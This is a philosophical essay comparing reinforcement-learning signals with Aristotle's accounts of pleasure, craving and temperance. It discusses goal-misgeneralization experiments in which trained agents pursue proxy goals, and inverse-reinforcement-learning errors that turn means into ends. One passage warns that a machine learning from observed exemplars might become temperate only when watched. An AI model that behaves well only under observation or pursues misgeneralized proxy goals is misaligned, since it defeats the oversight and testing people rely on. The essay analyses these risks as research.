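Suppose two agents each do a ten-step task with no discounting. One gets a reward of 10 on the last step and nothing before it, and the other gets a reward of 1 on every step. Once both have finished learning, the numbers look like this.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns at the end: value estimate before the step | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
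| Earns at the end: reward for the step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Earns at every step: value estimate before the step | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Earns at every step: reward for the step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction error, both agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On step 5, for example, the error is 0 + 10 − 10 = 0 for the agent that earns at the end and 1 + 5 − 6 = 0 for the other.

Before the first step, both agents have the same value estimate, and only the reward per step distinguishes them. After that, the agent that earns something at every step has the lower estimate, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the estimate were pleasure in acting. Its estimate falls from 10 to 1, although the last step is as rewarding as the first, while the other agent's estimate stays at 10 through nine steps that earn nothing. If value were pleasure in acting, a reader who found every page of a novel equally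 good would enjoy it less and less as the end approached.

Language models often learn under conditions like those of the agent that is rewarded at the end. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes a setup in which the model gets a score only for a completed response, and notes that training commonly uses no discount. The critic's estimate at each word is then a prediction of the final score.

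A value estimate depends on what the agent expects later, so it can change even when the present step does not. A defender of the estimate could say that it falls only because the task ends. If an activity goes on forever, earns 1 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.9, its value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 at every step. That looks more like Aristotle's pleasure, which is whole at every moment. But if the agent learns that the next step will be its last, the value drops at once from 10 to 1, though the step itself is the same as before. A pianist who hears that the hall will close after this piece may be disappointed, but she can still enjoy the piece as much as she would have.

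The argument's conclusion seems right, because a value estimate can change a great deal while the present activity stays the same. The example shows only that the reward per step is a better candidate for pleasure in acting than the value estimate is. It doesn't establish that the reward and the pleasure are the same.

### Pleasant expectations

Expecting something can be pleasant. People felt better just after choosing a promising picture, before they saw the result, and Aristotle counts hopes among the pleasures. A person predicts tomorrow's events today, so the prediction could be pleasant now even though it is about the future.

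On Aristotle's account, though, the pleasure of expecting is separate from the pleasure of acting. A bricklayer who daydreams about the finished house enjoys the daydream, and may lay the bricks worse because of it.

*On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) gives a more serious reason to doubt the argument. Carruthers uses "valence" for the pleasant or unpleasant side of any feeling, whereas Byrnes uses it for how attractive a thought is. Carruthers argues that valence represents value. If pleasure just is the mind's way of representing how good something is, a value estimate seems like the right kind of thing to be pleasure.

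He uses "value" to mean adaptive value, which belongs to things like food and safety that helped our ancestors survive, and to whatever we have learned to connect with them. The representation comes in degrees and needs no concepts, much as people can see that one crowd is bigger than another without counting. Valence reliably carries information about adaptive value, and that is why it guides learning and choice as it does. This is enough for valence to represent value on several leading theories of representation.

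The philosophers Barlassina and Hayward defend a rival view, that pleasure is the command "more of me!" and displeasure the command "less of me!" This would directly explain why pleasure strengthens an activity. Carruthers objects that people stare at gruesome accidents, when "less of me!" should make them look away. He adds that the brain areas most involved in valence are not the ones that plan actions. The accident example is not conclusive, since curiosity might keep people looking despite the horror, but the evidence from the brain makes the command theory less attractive.

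Even if Carruthers is right about valence, it does not follow that a critic's estimate is pleasure. In his account of learning, someone about to eat an apple recalls a stored value and expects a certain amount of pleasure. If eating the apple produces a higher or lower valence than expected, the stored value changes. The person compares the valence with the estimate, so the valence is closer to the reward. A stored value need not feel like anything, since most people have one for hundreds of foods they aren't thinking about.

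Carruthers also thinks that imagining an outcome and making progress toward a goal both produce valence. A value estimate could therefore cause pleasure when a person calls it up. This supports the idea that expectation is pleasant, but it doesn't make the estimate itself pleasure in acting.

Representing value is not enough to make something a pleasure, since a price tag represents value too. On Carruthers's account, valence differs from other representations of value partly because it influences decisions, corrects stored values and competes for attention. A critic's estimate helps to correct stored values, but in many programs it has no direct influence on decisions or attention.

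Carruthers also explains why wanting and liking can separate. On his account, the brain's appraisal of a situation directly produces urges to act and separately produces valence. If McClure and colleagues are right that the value estimate draws an animal to a cue, the estimate seems to belong with the urges.

### Whether an accurate estimate can be craving

Craving here means wanting something more than the liking received or the worth expected warrants. An accurate value estimate equals the expected worth, so it can't exceed it. The agent whose estimate stays at 10 through nine unrewarded steps is about to earn exactly 10.

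Translations of Aristotle use "craving" more loosely. In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that even a temperate person craves, but craves the right things, in the right way and at the right time. He objects to excess. The intemperate person "loves such pleasures more than they are worth", and suffers while merely craving them. Nothing in the waiting agent corresponds to that suffering, because its reward and its prediction error are both zero until the last step.

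Wanting can still become excessive in several ways. In Redish's model of cocaine, the estimate itself becomes too high. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the estimate stays accurate, but a sensitized dopamine system multiplies its motivational effect. An estimate can also be out of date. If the final reward disappears after training, the waiting agent's estimate is 10 too high until further learning corrects it, which never happens if the agent has stopped learning.

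A value estimate can also be accurate about a reward that isn't worth much. Aristotle says that people can go wrong by delighting in the wrong things, as well as by delighting too much. A program that receives a reward of 1 for every sweet taste could predict its sweet tastes perfectly even though its owner wanted it to find nourishing food.

If a value estimate is accurate and influences what the learner does, it is closest to ordinary wanting, like a thirsty person's desire for water. Pleasure in acting and craving are therefore not the only options.

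### The six tests

The argument from prediction concerns only the value estimate. The table applies the six tests from Aristotle's account to the other signals as well. The shaping signal here is Dayan's extra reward, and I(M;E) measures flow.

| Test | Reward | Prediction error | Value estimate | Shaping signal | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present throughout the doing | Only if every step earns something | No, zero after learning | Partly, but it changes with what is left | No, zero unless the hint changes | Yes, while the result is uncertain |
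| Specific to the activity | No, one number for everything | No, one number | No, one number | No, one number | No, a bit is a bit in any game |
| Strengthens the activity | During training, if it scores the doing | During training, until it fades | Partly, it can favor continuing | Early in training, then it cancels | Partly, it absorbs people, but nobody measured skill |
| Tracks how well one does it | Only if it scores skill and not just winning | No, it tracks surprise | Partly, it tracks likely success | Only if the hint measures skill | No, near zero for an expert |
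| Needs no prior lack | Yes, unless programmers tie it to a need | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separates glad from self-controlled | Yes for the two clerks, by the programmers' choice | No, zero for both after learning | No, higher for the penalized clerk | Only if someone builds it in | No, both are sure they can refuse |

The value estimate does worst on the most important test for the two officials. It is higher for clerk B, which is penalized for refusing the bribe, than for clerk A, which is rewarded for refusing. If the estimate measured gladness, clerk B would be refusing more gladly than clerk A.

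Reward does better, but only if a programmer makes it depend on the quality of each step, gives it throughout the activity, and sets it lower for a grudging refusal. It would then pass every test except being specific to the activity. But the programmer would need some other way to recognize skill and to tell a grudging refusal from a glad one, so the reward would record the programmer's judgment without explaining what makes a refusal glad.

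The shaping signal fails the test of being present throughout because it is a *change* in the hint φ. A sweet taste that stays equally sweet adds nothing to the signal after the first moment. Treating the level of φ as the pleasure would fix this, but it would be a different theory, because Dayan's explanation of why liking speeds up learning depends on the change.

### One scale for every pleasure

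None of the five signals is specific to the activity. This is hard to fix by adjusting a formula, because a single number can vary only in size, not in kind. In *Book 10*, Aristotle says that the activities of thought differ in kind from those of the senses, and that the pleasures that complete them therefore differ in kind too.

Pleasure can vary in both amount and kind, so amounts alone are not the difficulty. In *Book 10*, Aristotle answers opponents who thought pleasure was too indefinite to be good because people can be more or less pleased. He replies that people can also be more or less just, and nobody concludes that justice is bad. One person can enjoy geometry more than another does, while both enjoy it in a different way from a bath.

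A single scale can even explain why Aristotle's flute lovers lose track of a discussion when someone starts to play, because the flute would score higher than the discussion.

A value estimate fits proper pleasure less well, because proper pleasure belongs to one activity and improves it. A program that receives only one number can't distinguish 3 points for following an argument from 3 points for an unrelated prize that arrive at the same moment, so either would train it equally well. Yet the children whom Lepper rewarded for drawing drew less once the rewards stopped, which suggests that a prize is a poor substitute for enjoying drawing.

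Carruthers's theory partly answers this. He thinks the brain binds valence to what a person is perceiving or imagining, so the same amount of valence could be part of two very different experiences. The difference in kind between the two pleasures would come from the geometry and the bath themselves. This may explain why the pleasures feel different, but Strohl would object that it still assumes they share an ingredient.

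Another answer is to use several signals. Carruthers says it may be better to speak of a common scale than of a common currency, because largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, though people can compare the two. A program could likewise keep one signal for each activity and compare them only when it has to choose. Smith and Read's model of salt already has separate values for separate needs. The designer would have to decide how to weigh the signals against each other, but only for making choices, since a creature could enjoy two things differently without ever ranking them. The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a program with one reward has Aristotle's pleasure, but a much weaker reason to doubt that any program could have it.

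### The coin that moved

Researchers can learn more about what a critic values by changing something after training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an actor-critic program on CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

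The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

To see what the critic had learned, they gave it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also made the end wall permeable. The estimate was highest just before the wall, so if the actor's behavior had matched the critic's estimates, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right.

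The program therefore had three targets. Its reward came from the coin, its critic put the highest value on a place by the wall, and its actor moved right. During training, these had always coincided.

This makes it hard to identify the value estimate with liking the coin. It is almost as hard to call the estimate wanting, at least in this program, because the actor left the place with the highest estimate every time. McClure and colleagues' simulated rat uses the prediction error to choose each step, but the CoinRun actor had already learned its policy and did not need the critic to run it.

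The same researchers found something closer to craving in a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but the test reversed that ratio. The agent still routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. The game displayed pictures of the keys it already held in a corner, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to collect those. We don't know whether anything in it resembled a feeling of wanting them.

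#### Later work

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment and got the same result. It also reports that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20 percent of a level later found coins anywhere in the level. Langosco's group had found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that continued learning on the changed levels also came to pursue the coin, although it got no information about rewards there.

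A few unusual levels are not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept running to the corner unless about 10 percent of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1 percent was enough.

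Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why ordinary training can miss the problem. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and is in the corner in 99 levels out of 100. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns 0.99 on average, so training has little left to correct. Its *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible result, is 0 in those 99 levels and 1 in the other. The researchers therefore used methods that look for levels with high regret and train on those more often. These methods taught the mouse to go for the cheese in many cases where ordinary training failed, but they sometimes failed too, especially when the unusual levels were very rare or the program estimated regret badly.

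The definition of the problem is still somewhat loose. Langosco's group requires that the agent act in a goal-directed way and get low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they do not formally define low reward. This could matter for an agent that collects the coin half the time, though it hardly matters for one that runs past the only coin.

An employer could test an official in a similar way. If her honesty and good audits have always gone together, we cannot tell from her record which of them she cares about. The equivalent of moving the coin would be to offer her a bribe that no audit could discover. If she took it, we would know that she had not cared much about honesty, but if she refused, we still would not know whether she did so gladly.

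### Signals that end with training

The CoinRun experimenters could examine the critic because they had kept it, but many developers don't keep theirs. Qi and colleagues say the critic in their method "is discarded after training". *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reports that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy, and that those who train value models usually do not save or release them.

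Some training uses no critic. In the group-based methods that Qi and colleagues describe, a language model writes several answers to a question and the program compares their scores. If two of four answers are right and score 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.5. In a simple version, every word in a right answer then gets a credit of +0.5 and every word in a wrong one gets −0.5. A clumsy step in a right answer gets the same credit as the insight that solved the problem, so the credit does not measure how well the model did each part. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), developers have used this kind of training on a large scale for open reasoning models such as QwQ-32B.

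Rewards, prediction errors and shaping signals are used to change the program, so they usually stop when training ends. If liking is any of these, a language model in ordinary use has none while it works, however much it had in training. This matters on Aristotle's account because practice, like training, leaves a lasting disposition, but the pleasure that is a sign of virtue comes with each new act. A program that kept the disposition and lost the signal would resemble an official who always returns bribes and feels nothing about it.

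There are exceptions. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) keeps using a value model to guide a language model's search for an answer, which helped even after the language model had been trained with reinforcement learning. Programs that keep learning from rewards while in use would also keep their signals.

Trained language models may also contain something similar. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained small networks to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. The networks could do this using fewer than 1 percent of the model's neurons, even before the model had written a word. The researchers call these value neurons. Another small set, which they call dopamine neurons, tracked changes in the chance of success. In one example, their activity peaked when the model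 unexpectedly found a critical step, and in another it dipped when the model made a logical mistake.

Xu and colleagues then switched off the top 1 percent of value neurons in one layer of a model. Its score on a set of math problems fell from 75 to 37 percent, while switching off the same number of random neurons did no harm. The model's recall of facts barely changed. This suggests that the value neurons help with reasoning and are not just a by-product of it. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because some of these neurons may simply be unusually active, and losing them could disrupt the model for other reasons.

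If the finding holds up, a language model can still have a value estimate after its critic is gone. But the value neurons predict whether the answer will be right, so the same objection would apply to them as to the critic. A model could have a high chance of success whether or not anything in it corresponded to enjoying the problem.

### Learning temperance from exemplars

Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, propose that engineers could give a machine virtues, including temperance, partly by having it learn from people who already have them. The machine would observe how these people behave, infer the reward function that best explains their behavior (a method called inverse reinforcement learning), and then train on that function. Berberich and Diepold suggest asking many people to show how they would act in a range of situations, because there are too few records of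 historical saints and heroes, and those people's circumstances were too different from ours.

They hope that a temperate machine would not try to improve itself without limit, since that would be excessive, and would not want to remove its temperance, which would be part of its character. They treat reward as similar to bodily pleasure, though they admit the comparison is imperfect. They also set aside whether such a machine would really be moral or only simulate morality.

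The proposal is attractive because nobody has to write down exactly how much of everything is enough, which would probably be impossible. But Aristotle distinguishes temperate people from self-controlled people by what they enjoy, and the machine has data only on what they do.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In an illustration with made-up numbers, two people with these different motives can make exactly the same choices.

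| | Enjoyment now | Health later | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys vegetables: vegetables | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Enjoys vegetables: ice cream | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eats vegetables for health: vegetables | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Eats vegetables for health: ice cream | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Vegetables are worth 1 more than ice cream to both people. If the probability of a choice is a logistic function of this difference, both will choose vegetables about 73 percent of the time. A common method of inferring rewards from choices assumes that people compare only the rewards contained in the options they are shown. It would assign eating vegetables a reward 1 higher than eating ice cream for both people, which is correct only for the first. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people choose between single steps and take the future into account, this method recovers their value function rather than their reward function.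 With longer stretches of behavior, it recovers a mixture of the two.

In the case of temperance, a machine that learned from a self-controlled person, who refuses cake and regrets it, could end up with a positive reward for refusing cake. If liking were reward, the machine would enjoy refusing more than its teacher does. Aristotle wants people to enjoy abstaining, but the machine's enjoyment would come from a mistake about the teacher, and the same mistake can produce excess.

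Marklund and colleagues demonstrate this with an imaginary world of three states, which we can turn into a pianist's working life. She waits 15 days on average for a booking (worth 0 per day), spends a day rehearsing, which she dislikes (−1), and gives a concert the next day (20). The cycle takes 17 days and totals 19, or about 1.1 per day. Because she reliably chooses to rehearse, a machine might infer that rehearsing is worth 2. By that measure, the cycle totals 22, or about 1.3 per day, while rehearsing every day yields 2 per day. The machine would therefore rehearse every day and never give a concert. By the pianist's own values, that yields −1 per day, the worst possible result.

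Even if the pianist were moderate, the machine that learned from her could keep seeking more rehearsal without limit. Like the agent that collected useless keys, it would treat a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, even a slight confusion of means and ends is enough to cause this behavior if the final reward is large and hard to reach again. They do not prove it for the real world, where many such mistakes are probably harmless.

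Berberich and Diepold's way of collecting examples adds another risk. They expect people who know they are being recorded to behave better than usual. That would improve the examples, but good behavior would always occur together with being observed, just as the coin always appeared together with the wall. The machine might learn to be temperate only when someone is watching. Their claim that it would not want to change its character doesn't remove this risk, because being temperate only when watched would be the character it had learned.

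A better set of examples would include choices that separate the possible motives. Researchers could offer Alice an ice cream that is as healthy as the vegetables, or ask people about times when they gave something up and nobody knew. They could also ask the exemplars how they felt about abstaining, and record their faces while they abstained. This evidence would help a machine tell a temperate teacher from a self-controlled one. To become temperate in Aristotle's sense, the machine would also need something that counts as enjoying its own abstaining, which it would not get by copying the teacher's choices.
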